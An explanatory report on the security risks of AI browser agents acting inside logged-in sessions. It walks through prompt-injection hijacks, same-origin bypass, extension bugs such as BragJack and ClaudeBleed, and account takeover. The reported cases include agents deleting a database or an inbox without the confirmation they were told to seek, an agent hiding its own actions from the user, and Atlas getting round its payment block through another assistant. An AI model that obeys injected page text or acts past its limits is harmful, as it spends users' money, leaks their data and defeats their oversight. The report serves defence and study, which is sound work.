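# Security consequences of browser agents that buy goods and use logged-in accounts

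## What is a browser agent, and what can it do in a user's name?

A browser agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on websites by reading pages, clicking, typing and submitting forms. The user states a goal in ordinary language, such as booking a parking space or paying a bill. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, then chooses each step, and conventional software performs it in a browser.

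A browser agent carries out a sequence of actions across several sites, whereas autofill mainly enters stored details into a form and a chatbot with web search mostly retrieves and summarises. Business Standard's *Google expands Gemini in Chrome with 'auto browse' in India* gives grocery orders and hotel searches as examples. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, puts browser agents in their own category and rates their risks higher, because they can run in the background, start on a trigger and complete transactions directly. When an agent orders something from inside a user's account, the shop receives it as an order from that user.

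### How an agent works through a task

Suppose a user asks an agent to reorder last month's dishwasher tablets. The agent opens the shop's website and observes the page. Its language model takes that observation and the user's request and outputs one command, perhaps a click on the link to past orders. The software clicks the link, the list of orders loads, and the agent observes the new page. The next command is a click on "buy again". The agent then goes through the basket to the checkout page, which has the saved address and card, and clicks the button that places the order. Nobody wrote a script for this shop, and the same loop would work, more or less, on a site that the agent's developers have never seen.

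A browser agent can observe a page as a screenshot, a text outline, or both. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes the trade-off, based on experience running a commercial agent made by FillApp, which Vardanyan founded. A screenshot preserves the page's layout, but the model has to find the exact point to click. In tests in October 2025, OpenAI's Atlas browser sometimes took several minutes to pick a date in a calendar with 24-pixel cells.

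The text outline usually comes from the accessibility tree, a simplified version of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers. It leaves out decoration and lists headings, buttons and text boxes with their labels. In one of Vardanyan's examples, a form field that takes more than 100 lines of the page's code shrinks to two lines in the tree, each with a reference number. To fill in the field, the model only has to output a "type" command with that number and the text. But many sites leave buttons unlabelled, and a pop-up window can cover elements that the tree still lists, so Vardanyan's agent combines the tree with a screenshot. By its developer's own 2025 figures, the agent completed about 85% of 53 browser challenges, compared with 95.7% for people.

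Whichever method an agent uses, the model receives the words on the page in the same input as the user's request and chooses its next command based on all of it. This makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, someone places text or images in content that an AI system reads, so that the system treats them as instructions. Here the term means the indirect form, in which the content comes from a third party rather than the user, such as a product review containing an order to change the delivery address. A hijack occurs when the attacker gets the agent to pursue the attacker's goal with the user's access.

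### Why an open session is enough

How much an attacker gains by hijacking an agent depends on what the agent can already reach, and cookies mostly determine that. When a user logs in, the website checks the password, and perhaps a code from the user's phone, then issues a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends back with every later request. As long as the cookie stays valid, the website treats the browser as a known user. This is called a logged-in session, and it may last minutes at a bank and months at a shop.

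An agent that clicks inside that browser sends the same cookie. It needs neither the password nor the code from the phone, because the website already checked both at login. If the shop also keeps a card and an address on file, the agent can place a paid order in a few clicks. Some websites ask for the password or a fresh code before a sensitive change, but otherwise an open session is enough. This is why OpenAI, in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, told administrators to remind users that cookie and session files are sensitive data.

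Some browser agents can also sign in to accounts where no session is open yet. Gemini in Chrome, Google's browser assistant, can sign in to a site through Google Password Manager once the user has given permission. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the password manager does not share the password with Gemini, and the user can review the list of permitted sites and remove any of them. When ChatGPT operates a browser on OpenAI's servers, the user types the username and password into a separate sign-in form. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes this form as invisible to the model. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* explains that the service then keeps the cookie so that the agent can return to the account later.

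These designs keep the password from the model, so a hijacked agent cannot give it away. They do not by themselves limit what the agent does after signing in.

### Where the agent runs, and what it can reach there

Developers sell browser agents in three main forms, and the form largely decides which sessions the agent can use.

A complete AI browser replaces the user's ordinary one. Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity, is the best-known example still available. People who switch tend to bring their accounts with them. When OpenAI launched Atlas, it invited new users to import their saved passwords, bookmarks and browsing history when they first opened it. An agent in such a browser can run alongside every account the user opens during the day. The AI Agent Index's *Opera Neon* entry, however, describes an agent that works in a sealed-off environment resembling a blank Opera browser,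 so that agent starts without the user's sessions.

An extension adds the agent to a browser that the user already has, often solely to give it access to existing sessions. OpenAI recommends its extension for tasks on sites where the user is signed in, such as Gmail, LinkedIn and Salesforce. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* lists the permissions that Chrome may request at installation, which include reading and changing all the user's data on all websites, reading and changing the browsing history on all signed-in devices, and managing downloads. Claude in Chrome, the extension from the AI company Anthropic, relies on Chrome's "debugger" permission, which Anthropic says lets Claude click buttons, type and take screenshots. Such permissions limit what an extension could do. Within those limits, OpenAI's extension by default asks the user before it interacts with each new website. The user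 can approve a site permanently or turn the question off altogether, a setting that OpenAI labels as an elevated risk.

Google and Microsoft build Gemini and Copilot into their own browsers, Chrome and Edge, so the user installs nothing extra. 9to5Google (2026) reported at the launch of auto browse, Google's agent feature, that it works in a tab of the user's own Chrome and acts on the user's device, while the model runs in the cloud. What it can reach is similar to what an agent installed as an extension can reach.

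A remote browser runs on the developer's computers, so it can keep working after the user has closed their own. ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps its own cookies and sessions and, according to OpenAI, does not use the open tabs, saved passwords or existing sign-ins of the browser on the user's device. It therefore starts with no access to the user's accounts. But when the user signs in to a site for a task, that session lasts until it expires or the user clears it, so over some weeks the remote browser may collect a fair number of signed-in accounts. The separation mainly protects accounts that the user has never signed in to there.

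Some products fall in between. The ChatGPT desktop app contains a browser that runs on the user's machine but does not share the user's Chrome profile, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. The document directs users to the Chrome extension when a task needs an existing session. Anthropic's Claude desktop app has a comparable browser, with the same browsing capabilities as Claude in Chrome. The same developer's agent may therefore have very different access depending on which browser the user opens.

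### The products of 2026 and the end of Atlas

Google launched auto browse on desktop computers in January 2026, at first only for its more expensive subscriptions. It has since brought the feature to desktops and Android phones in India, and in December 2026 it added subscribers to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*). So more people now have an agent in their everyday browser and no longer need to seek out a specialist product.

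OpenAI went the same way and gave up its own browser. It launched ChatGPT Atlas for macOS on 21 October 2025, the day Axios published *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025). According to the notice it prepared for users, OpenAI planned to announce the retirement on 9 July 2026 and shut Atlas down on 9 August 2026. A later notice, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, confirms that the browser is retired and receives no more updates. If OpenAI kept to its schedule, Atlas lasted about nine and a half months.

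OpenAI moved Atlas's agent functions into the desktop app's built-in browser, a Chrome extension and the cloud browser. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT Atlas browser* interprets the shutdown as a sign that OpenAI thinks users do not necessarily want a separate AI browser. Flaws in Atlas described in security research from 2025 therefore concern software that OpenAI no longer supports, and researchers have to test afresh whether its successors share them.

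### How much the user still decides

Two agents with the same access can differ greatly in how often they stop to ask the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without the user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before every action. Its scale has five levels, each named after the role left to the user. The paper's running example is a research report, but the scale also applies fairly easily to the dishwasher tablets example.

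| Level | User's role | What reordering the tablets would look like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Operator | The user does the shopping; the agent helps on request, for instance by finding the old order |
| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent share the steps, and the user can take over the page at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks about preferences such as brand or pack size; the user answers but may have no way to take over |
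| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone and turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a login or wants approval for the purchase |
| L5 | Observer | The agent completes the order; the user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch |

The 2025 AI Agent Index applies this scale to real products. Staufer and colleagues rate browser agents, including Comet, at L4 to L5, and note that Comet proceeds on its own once the user has started it. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that works in a remote browser from within the chat window, gets L2 to L4 because it requires the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout. The ratings describe the market on 31 December 2025. The team based them on public documents and, where possible, on trying demos, but did not run experiments on how the agents behave. This is a real limitation because the industry publishes little about safety.

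The ratings also fit the products of 2026 only loosely. Google lists steps that Gemini in Chrome may hand back to the user, including finalising a payment, accepting terms of service and creating an account. Google also says Gemini "aims to ask" for confirmation before sending messages, changing the user's data, submitting forms or opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data. OpenAI says its cloud browser asks for confirmation before bookings and payments and lets the user take control. An agent is at L4 when it stops before payment, but Feng and colleagues associate the user's ability to take over the page with L2. Applying the L4 to L5 rating to these two products would probably overstate how freely they act.

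However, both companies word their commitments as design aims, and they depend on the agent recognising which steps need approval. Feng and colleagues list that recognition among the open problems of L4, along with the tendency of bored users to approve whatever appears in front of them. In the case of the tablets, the confirmation before payment is the user's last chance to notice a wrong address or ten times the intended quantity. The agent can do a good deal before then without paying for anything, because reading an inbox or opening an account page may not trigger a request for approval.

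## How can a web page take control of an agent that is logged in?

An ordinary browser keeps a hostile page out of the user's other accounts by enforcing the same-origin policy, under which one website cannot read another website's data. Suppose a user has a bank's website open in one tab and an attacker's page in another. The attacker's page runs scripts, which are small programs, in the same browser that holds the bank's login cookie. Those scripts cannot read the balance in the bank tab, alter the transfer form or copy the cookie.

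A page's origin is the scheme (http or https), host name and port number in its address. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the browser labels a page's data and scripts with the page's origin, then compares the labels whenever a script tries to read something. The browser refuses if any part differs, so even the http and https versions of the same address count as different origins. The check does not consider what the script is for.

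The policy also applies to frames, the rectangles in which many websites display a page from somewhere else, usually for an advert, a video or a payment form. If a frame and the page around it have different origins, neither can read the other's contents.

A browser does not stop a user from copying an account number from the bank tab and pasting it into any other page. Wang and colleagues do not count this as a violation, because the user knows about the transfer and has authorised it.

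### How an agent carries data between sites

A browser's same-origin policy generally stops scripts on one site from reading data on another. It does not restrict a browser agent in this way, because the agent reads and clicks where the user would. Many useful tasks require moving data between origins, such as copying a booking reference from an email into an airline's website.

An attack on the bank customer could go like this:

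1. The user asks the agent to summarise a page, perhaps a forum thread. The page contains text from the attacker that directs the agent to the user's bank.
2. If the model treats that text as part of its task, it outputs a command to open the bank's website. The browser attaches the bank's cookie, and the bank returns the account page.
3. The agent reads the account page, so the balance is now in the model's input.
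4. The model outputs a command to type the balance into a form on the attacker's page, or to fill in the bank's own transfer form, and the software carries it out.

No script read anything across origins, so the browser had nothing to block. The bank received requests from its customer's browser, with the customer's cookie, in an order the customer might plausibly have clicked. A bank that requires a fresh code before each transfer would block the payment in the last step, but it would already have disclosed the balance. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib argued in October 2025 that such attacks make the same-origin policy irrelevant, "because the assistant executes with the user's authenticated privileges". Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, but their argument does not depend on who makes the browser.

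Websites have faced a cruder form of this attack, cross-site request forgery, for years. A hostile page makes the browser send a request to another site, and the browser attaches that site's cookie. Websites commonly defend themselves by putting a secret value into their own forms and rejecting any request without it. The same-origin policy prevents the hostile page from reading the value. This defence doesn't stop an agent controlled by a hostile page, because the agent opens the genuine form and submits it with the secret value included.

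The attacker may not need to send the agent to the bank. Agents keep an interaction history of what they have seen and done in the current task or chat, and the model draws on it at each step. If the user had the agent check a bank statement ten minutes ago, the figures may still be in that history when the agent reaches a hostile page. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) divides the danger into separate flows of data. Hostile text that enters the chat can plant false information there. If the agent can also send data to an attacker's server, the chat history can leak. If the agent also has tools that fetch private data into the chat, the attacker can steal that data too.

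An agent can carry data between sites even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues tested this on BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, with pages that contained a frame from another site. They asked the agent to summarise the page and write the summary into a text box on it. With every combination of model and website they tried, the agent put private data from the frame into the box 100% of the time. They saw no such leaks when the agent visited two separate pages in turn and neither contained an attacker's text. The frame test was built to produce a leak, but it shows that the agent bypassed the browser's separation between sites and had no rule of its own to replace it. The same would be true on a hostile page.

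### A deputy that cannot tell who is giving the orders

This is an example of a confused deputy, an old term in computer security for a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority. When the user has given the agent access to a bank account, an attacker doesn't need their own access as long as the agent will act on the attacker's text.

Conventional software usually handles this problem by checking on whose behalf each request is made and allowing only what that person may do. A language model cannot reliably tell who is asking, because the user's request and the page's text reach it in the same input. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give less weight to commands in web content. But the markers are part of the same input, and training makes the model less likely to obey the page without ruling it out.

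Programmers largely solved a similar problem in databases by sending the command and the customer's data separately, so a name typed into a form cannot run as a command. A language model on its own has no equivalent way to separate commands from data.

A developer also cannot simply train the model to ignore every instruction on a page, because the agent must follow some of them to finish its task. A checkout page, for example, may require the customer to choose a delivery slot before continuing. The model therefore has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's task, and an attacker can write one that appears to. Images can carry malicious instructions just as text can. Olejnik warns in *Security vulnerabilities in AI-powered web browsers* that an agent may treat both a website's code and its visible content as commands.

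Some products made it unnecessarily hard for the model to tell the user's instructions from a page's text. Chaikin and Sahib found that Comet extracted text from screenshots, including text too faint for a person to notice, and passed it to the model without distinguishing it from the user's question. Another AI browser, Fellou, sent a page's contents to its model even when the user had only asked it to open the page. Separating page text from the user's request more clearly would have made both products less likely to follow a page's instructions, but would not have ruled it out.

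The most pessimistic view is that no reduction in the odds of a successful attack will be enough. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, repeated his expectation that the whole concept of an agentic browser extension is "fatally flawed" and cannot be built safely. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, make the narrower and more easily defended claim that where an agent can read across origins, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Security then depends on how a model tends to behave rather than on a fixed rule, and attackers can keep trying new wording until something works.

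### Seven browsers in the University of Washington study

Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington wanted to know which products had given up the protection. They assumed that prompt injection sometimes works, as others had repeatedly shown, and examined what the software around the model would then allow. They tested seven products on a Mac in late January and early February 2026, and tested Atlas both with and without Agent Mode, the setting that let it act on pages.

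The researchers built test pages on two domains, each with its own facts about a fictional Alice. The outer page said that she liked cats, while a frame inside it said that she liked horses. They then asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame. Other pages tested whether the agent could read text further down the page, hidden elements, content that depended on a cookie, and words typed into ordinary and password fields.

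They did all this by hand. They recorded that an agent had a behaviour after one success, and after a failure they tried at least three more times in fresh chats. This makes sense for a security test, because an attacker may need only one success, but it doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs.

| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into a page when the user asks | Followed instructions on the test page |
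| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes, through auto browse | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
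| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The products' abilities differed widely. Copilot read tabs from different sites without asking but did not seem to detect frames. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude in Chrome could both read a password that the page displayed as dots. Claude in Chrome was the only product that would run its own scripts inside a page, including inside a frame from another site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider this the most dangerous ability an agent could have, because such a script can do anything the page's own code can do. All seven products had access to pages as the logged-in user saw them, although Atlas in Agent Mode had it only after the user switched on its logged-in setting.

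Four agents could both read a frame from another origin and type into a page: Atlas in Agent Mode, Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome and Comet. This kind of theft requires both abilities, because the agent must read the data and then type it where the attacker can get it.

The researchers completed the theft on Atlas. A user asked for a summary of a page, which contained instructions for the agent to include the contents of a frame from another site and enter the summary into a form. The form then submitted itself to a server that stood in for the attacker's. The attack also worked in reverse, with a hostile frame taking data from the page around it. This second version is more worrying because many ordinary pages carry third-party adverts. The first is harder to carry out, since modern websites often refuse to let other sites put their private pages in a frame, and browsers restrict the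 cookies that frames can use.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner found no working injection for the other three agents, though they had not tried to develop sophisticated ones. They inferred the danger from what those agents could do. Their basic test was a page with instructions to type harmless words into two boxes. They opened the page and asked each agent to take whatever actions the page specified. Atlas complied, while Gemini, Claude and Comet declined. The researchers attributed the refusals to the models' training.

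This test is hard to interpret. The user had told the agent to follow the page, so Atlas was not really hijacked when it complied, and the refusals suggest that the other companies had trained their models to be quite strict. With Claude in Chrome, the researchers used instructions in a frame to make the agent change the surrounding page, which came from a different site. However, a person first had to confirm the step in the chat, even though the researchers had set Claude to act without asking. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it lacked a complete injection attack.

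Wang and colleagues later tested Comet and Atlas by having the agent handle private data on one page and then visit a page containing an attacker's text. On imitation Google Forms, where the attacker controls the whole page, Comet leaked the data in 87 of 90 runs across three models. Atlas leaked it in 99 of 150 runs across five kinds of page. The pages were synthetic, and the team ran each combination of websites only three times per model because it had to operate both browsers by hand. Even so, Roesner and Kohlbrenner's inference about Comet looks correct. Wang and colleagues did not test Gemini in Chrome or Claude in Chrome. Atlas, the only product on which Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed their attack, no longer exists.

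The Washington study also describes a slower attack that needs no injected command. Several agents remember earlier chats and use them in later answers. When the researchers asked Comet about Alice near the end of the experiments, it listed animals from pages they had visited at various times. Similarly, an agent that once summarised a fake bank page could remember the fraudster's phone number and give it to the user who asks for the bank's number weeks later. Roesner and Kohlbrenner present this as a possibility and did not test it with a real bank or user, but the attack relies on an agent mixing sources, which did happen in their tests.

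### Bugs in the link between browser and agent

The attacks described so far work on software that functions as its developer intended. Attackers can also exploit ordinary programming mistakes, and those in the link between the model and the browser are the most useful to them.

Many browser agents have two parts. The model runs on the developer's servers and communicates through one of the developer's web pages, while a privileged component in the browser takes screenshots, opens tabs and clicks. The consultancy Ankura (2026) calls them the "brain" and the "body". The body must accept commands only from the brain. An attacker who can insert commands into the link between them can direct the body without tricking the model into misreading a web page.

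BragJack, which Gal Weizman of Forever Security published in September 2026, exploits this link in five products: Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. The user must already have installed a malicious extension. According to Хакер's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026), the extension needs only ordinary permission to change pages and network requests. Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* notes that ad blockers routinely hold the same permissions. The extension uses them to put its own code in a page that the privileged component trusts, and that code sends commands that the component accepts as genuine.

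The weak spot differed by product. In Chrome, Weizman reached the privileged part of Gemini through the web app that controls it. Comet's agent accepted commands from several Perplexity domains, including a test site with weaker protection. Edge had a timing flaw in the switch between its thinking and acting modes. According to Ankura, a trusted marketing page could pass requests to the side panel of Claude's agent.

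Weizman calls the technique "prompt forcing". A well-trained model may detect an attacker's instructions when they arrive in a web page. BragJack instead sends them through the channel reserved for genuine requests, where nothing marks them as suspect, so better resistance to hostile web pages would not stop the attack. In the test on Comet, the hijacked agent opened a mailbox, summarised the messages and sent the summary to another address.

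Two of the flaws have CVE numbers, which identify them in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. CVE-2026-0628 in Chrome scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity, and Google fixed it in January 2026. It could have given an extension access to local files, screenshots, the camera and the microphone, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. CVE-2026-55945 in Edge scored 4.2, and Microsoft fixed it in early July. The other three flaws have no CVE number, but Ankura reports that the vendors have patched them too.

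A malicious extension is dangerous even without an assistant to hijack. If it has permission to change every page, it can read the user's email whenever the user opens it, but it cannot normally switch on the camera or read files from the disk. Malwarebytes' *Chrome flaw let extensions hijack Gemini’s camera, mic, and file access* (2026) describes how a low-privilege extension could take over a privileged assistant and inherit its powers.

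The objection is even weaker against ClaudeBleed, a flaw in Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension that the browser security firm LayerX disclosed in May 2026, because the malicious extension needed no special permissions. Claude in Chrome accepted commands from any script running on claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website, without checking who had put the script there. LayerX built an extension that placed its own script on the page and used it to make Claude share a Google Drive file with an outsider and send emails in the user's name. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) compares the attack to a fake remote control.

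LayerX calls Claude a confused deputy in this attack, a description that fits both the extension and the model. The extension treated another program's script as Anthropic's own page. The model assessed whether each action was acceptable partly from the wording on the page, which the attacker could change. LayerX also found that the extension did not tie the user's approval firmly to a particular action, so an attacker's script could supply the approval instead.

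Attackers can sometimes exploit a bug of this kind without a malicious extension. TechRadar's *No clicks, no permission prompts. Just visit a page* describes ShadowPrompt, a vulnerability that the security company Koi Security found in Claude's Chrome extension. A flaw in a website under the claude.ai address let an outsider run a script there, and the user only had to visit the attacker's page. Anthropic fixed the vulnerability in version 1.0.41 of the extension.

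### What a patch can repair

Developers can, in principle, fix bugs in the link. These bugs occur when a component accepts commands from a sender it should reject, so the developer can define the correct senders, write the check and test it. Once the fix reaches users, attackers can no longer use that route, however persuasive their text is.

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic released version 1.0.70 of the extension to fix ClaudeBleed. The new version asked for approval before more actions but, according to LayerX, left the cause in place because it still did not verify who was sending the commands. LayerX then found a way to start Claude in the mode that acts without asking. AI Central's *Open Sesame!* says this took the researchers three hours. LayerX proposed authenticating the sender and making each approval valid for a single action, which is conventional security engineering and requires no advance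 in AI.

Most AI browsers build on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and Trail of Bits found many of them running versions weeks or months behind on security fixes. An attacker who hijacks the agent in such a browser could use it to exploit an unpatched flaw and take control of the whole browser.

Prompt injection has no comparable fix because there is no illegitimate sender to block. The user asked the agent to read the page, and the page's text reached the model through the normal route. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, which describes an attack on Atlas by the security company Zenity, attributes the weakness to the browser's basic design rather than to traditional software bugs. A developer can lower the success rate by training the model against known attacks, but cannot show that a newly worded attack will fail.

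A browser can reduce the risk by limiting the model's access. Firefox's AI Mode passed the Washington tests because Firefox itself composes what the model receives. When the user clicks a button to summarise a page, the browser sends the text of the outer page without the frames, and the model cannot click or type. An injected command could still distort the summary, but it could not submit a form. The same limits prevent the assistant from buying goods for the user. Researchers have proposed less restrictive designs, such as separate agents for separate sites, that would restore some of the old separation between sites while letting agents do more.

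Developers have mostly done the opposite, giving browser agents more ability to act. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Copilot in Edge in early 2026, it could not type into a page or click anything. By July, Microsoft was patching the flaw in the mode that lets Copilot act. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that people avoid agentic browsers altogether until the designs improve.

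## Why is the harm immediate, and how much of it can be undone?

If an attacker manipulates a chatbot into giving the wrong account number for a plumber's invoice, the customer still has to open the bank's website, type the number and approve the payment. They may notice at any point that the name doesn't match. A browser agent manipulated in the same way types the number into the transfer form for the customer. Staufer and colleagues likewise contrast chatbots, which often cause harm when people act on their output, with agents, which can cause it directly.

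*Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on correcting agents in the middle of a task, explains that software can always cut an agent's context, the text the model works from, back to an earlier point because it is only data. Software can only partly reverse the agent's changes to the outside world, and how much depends on the action. A user can close a chat that contains a bad answer, but closing it does not cancel an order or recall an email.

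"Immediate" here means that an action takes effect without a further human step. Some of these actions are easy to reverse and others are impossible to undo.

### What makes the effects direct

A hijacked agent can use the user's authority immediately because the session is already open. A thief with a stolen password usually has to log in from an unfamiliar device, which may prompt the website to ask for a code or send an alert. Vardanyan argues that even a 1% vulnerability rate is unacceptable for an agent with full access to banking, email and company systems. The 1% figure is illustrative, but one success in a hundred attempts could expose everything in those accounts.

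The attacker also doesn't need to persuade a person to do anything harmful. In a scam called ClickFix, attackers trick people into taking the malicious step themselves, so a suspicious person can refuse. The security company Zenity named its attacks on browser agents PleaseFix because the agent takes that step instead. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026), the user only has to ask for something routine, such as accepting a calendar invitation.

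Browser agents can be slow, as Atlas was with calendars, but they may still finish before the user can react. Two accidents with other kinds of agent, neither involving an attacker, show how little time the user can have. In 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, in nine seconds, according to its founder in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. Willison (2026) quotes a user who had told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then watched it delete an inbox. The user could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. A user who has left a browser agent working in the background may not know there is anything to stop.

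A hijack can also look like normal use. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) calls an injected instruction "on-topic" when it is meant to cause an unauthorised change within the user's own task. The change may be as small as a different recipient or amount. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a watch from a well-known brand and a seller whose hidden instructions make the agent buy a copy from a less reputable brand. A rule that limits the agent to shopping would block a detour to the user's bank but allow this purchase, which looks to the shop like an ordinary order.

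The user may see nothing odd either. In one of Zenity's attacks on Comet, the agent sent local files to the attacker and still gave the user the expected response. If the task had failed, the user might have investigated.

### From one account to the next

A hijacked agent can use one account to get into others, and email is the most useful one to start with. Websites commonly let users reset forgotten passwords through a link sent to their email address. An agent that can read the mailbox can request a reset at a shop, open the link and choose a new password, which gives it control of the shop account even if the user wasn't logged in there.

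Some websites also email a one-time code as a second check after the password. The code arrives in the browser the attacker is directing, so it is no longer a separate check. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that Zenity's researchers had Claude's extension log in to accounts by waiting for such emails. A code from an app on the user's phone is harder to get because the browser agent usually cannot see the phone.

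The attacker can also have the agent change the email address on an account. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a set of tests for detecting prompt injection, gives a Reddit example in which verification codes then go to the attacker, who gains control of the account.

A hijacked agent can reach even more accounts through a password manager. In Zenity's test on Comet, the agent got into the user's 1Password vault through its extension, as The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* reports. The user had already unlocked the extension, which by default stayed unlocked for up to eight hours, so the agent could use it too.

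*Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on web agents, argues that the harm depends on the whole sequence of actions rather than any single output. A user might ask an agent to open a mailbox, read a code or edit an address, but together these actions can transfer an account to a stranger.

### One page, many users

An attacker can target many agents with one piece of text, without choosing each victim. Commenters, reviewers, advertisers and sellers can all place text on websites they don't own, and every agent that opens the page may read it. Suppose 10,000 agents read a review containing malicious instructions and 1% follow them. The attacker would then have hijacked 100 agents.

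In practice the yield would be lower than this sum, because the agents run on different models and some users will not be logged in to the account the attacker wants. The website can also remove the review once someone reports it. This protects later visitors but does not help users whose agents have already acted on the review.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, Maria is logged in to her email and to an online shop that has her card on file. At 10:00 she asks her browser agent to buy printer ink, then joins a meeting. A review on the product page contains an attacker's instructions, disguised as an account check that the shop requires before each order, and the agent follows them.

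| Time | Action | What has happened by then | Who could notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:01 | The agent reads the reviews | Nothing has changed outside the browser | Nobody; the shop sees a customer reading reviews |
| 10:02 | The agent reads Maria's emails from the shop, then opens the attacker's web address with her home address and order history added to the end | The attacker has a copy of the data | Nobody, unless Maria is watching the screen |
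| 10:03 | The agent changes the email address on the shop account to the attacker's | Password resets now go to the attacker | The shop, if it checks such changes, and Maria, if she sees the notice that the shop sends to her old address |
| 10:04 | The agent deletes the notice and asks Maria to approve the payment for the ink | Maria approves the correct item at the correct price | Maria sees only the order she asked for |
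| 10:20 | The attacker resets the password, logs in and orders a phone with the saved card | The shop has an order for delivery to a parcel locker | The shop, because the device and delivery address are new |
| 11:00 | Maria leaves her meeting and finds a card alert for the phone | The shop has not yet sent it | Maria, for the first time without having to catch a notice before its deletion |

Maria first has a real chance to notice something is wrong at 10:03, after the attacker already has the data. The agent's confirmation step works as designed when she approves the ink she wanted, but it does not cover the phone, which the attacker orders without the agent.

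The example assumes that the agent doesn't ask before opening the mailbox or editing the account, and that the shop doesn't ask for the password before changing the email address. A password check at 10:03 would probably have prevented the takeover and the phone order, but the data had already been copied at 10:02.

### Which actions can be reversed

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the user must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. Cancelling an order may fail the second, because the shop has to agree. A message to a friend fails the third once the friend has read it.

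When an action can't be undone exactly, a further action may still bring the user to an acceptable result at a known and limited cost. For example, the user might get a refund minus a return fee. Waghmare and Sufi rank actions that can be remedied this way between those that the user can fully reverse and those that are hard to recover from or irreversible. Their ratings are fairly rough. Sufi reviewed 148 software tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and only 75 of the resulting ratings matched the draft ratings. For another 67 tools, Sufi's review rated the actions as harder to reverse than the draft did.

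The following table applies these ideas to actions that a hijacked agent might take.

| Action | Who could stop it | How quickly it takes effect | Can it practically be reversed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card purchase | The user, if the agent asks first; the card issuer; the shop, until dispatch | The order takes seconds, delivery usually hours or days | Often before dispatch; afterwards through a return or a disputed payment |
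| Bank transfer | The bank, by requiring a code or delaying the payment | Seconds for an instant payment | Only if a bank recovers or freezes the money in time |
| Message to contacts | The user, if the agent asks first; the messaging service, if it detects spam | Seconds | No, once someone has read it; the user can send a correction |
| Copied data | The agent's developer, by blocking the route out | Seconds | No, though the user can replace a leaked password or card number |
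| Changed password | The website, by asking for the old password or a fresh code | At once | Usually, if the user still controls the recovery email or phone |
| Deleted cloud resource | The provider, by asking for confirmation or delaying deletion | At once, or after a waiting period | If a backup or waiting period exists |

Whether an action can be undone can also depend on the setting. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text in plain text boxes, but Safari did not, and none of the three restored text from a rich-text editor. So if an agent closes the wrong tab, the user may lose an afternoon's writing or nothing at all.

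### Where cancelling and disputing help

A fraudulent purchase need not become a lasting loss, because shops routinely cancel mistaken orders and customers can dispute card payments. These remedies work well for physical goods that have not yet shipped. In Maria's case, the shop still has the phone, and she has lost little more than time. They are less effective for a gift card delivered by email, which the attacker may spend within minutes.

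Some agents also stop before paying, as Google and OpenAI say theirs are designed to do. This prevents some purchases, but Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports that in one Zenity test, Atlas got around its own block by having Amazon's shopping assistant complete the order.

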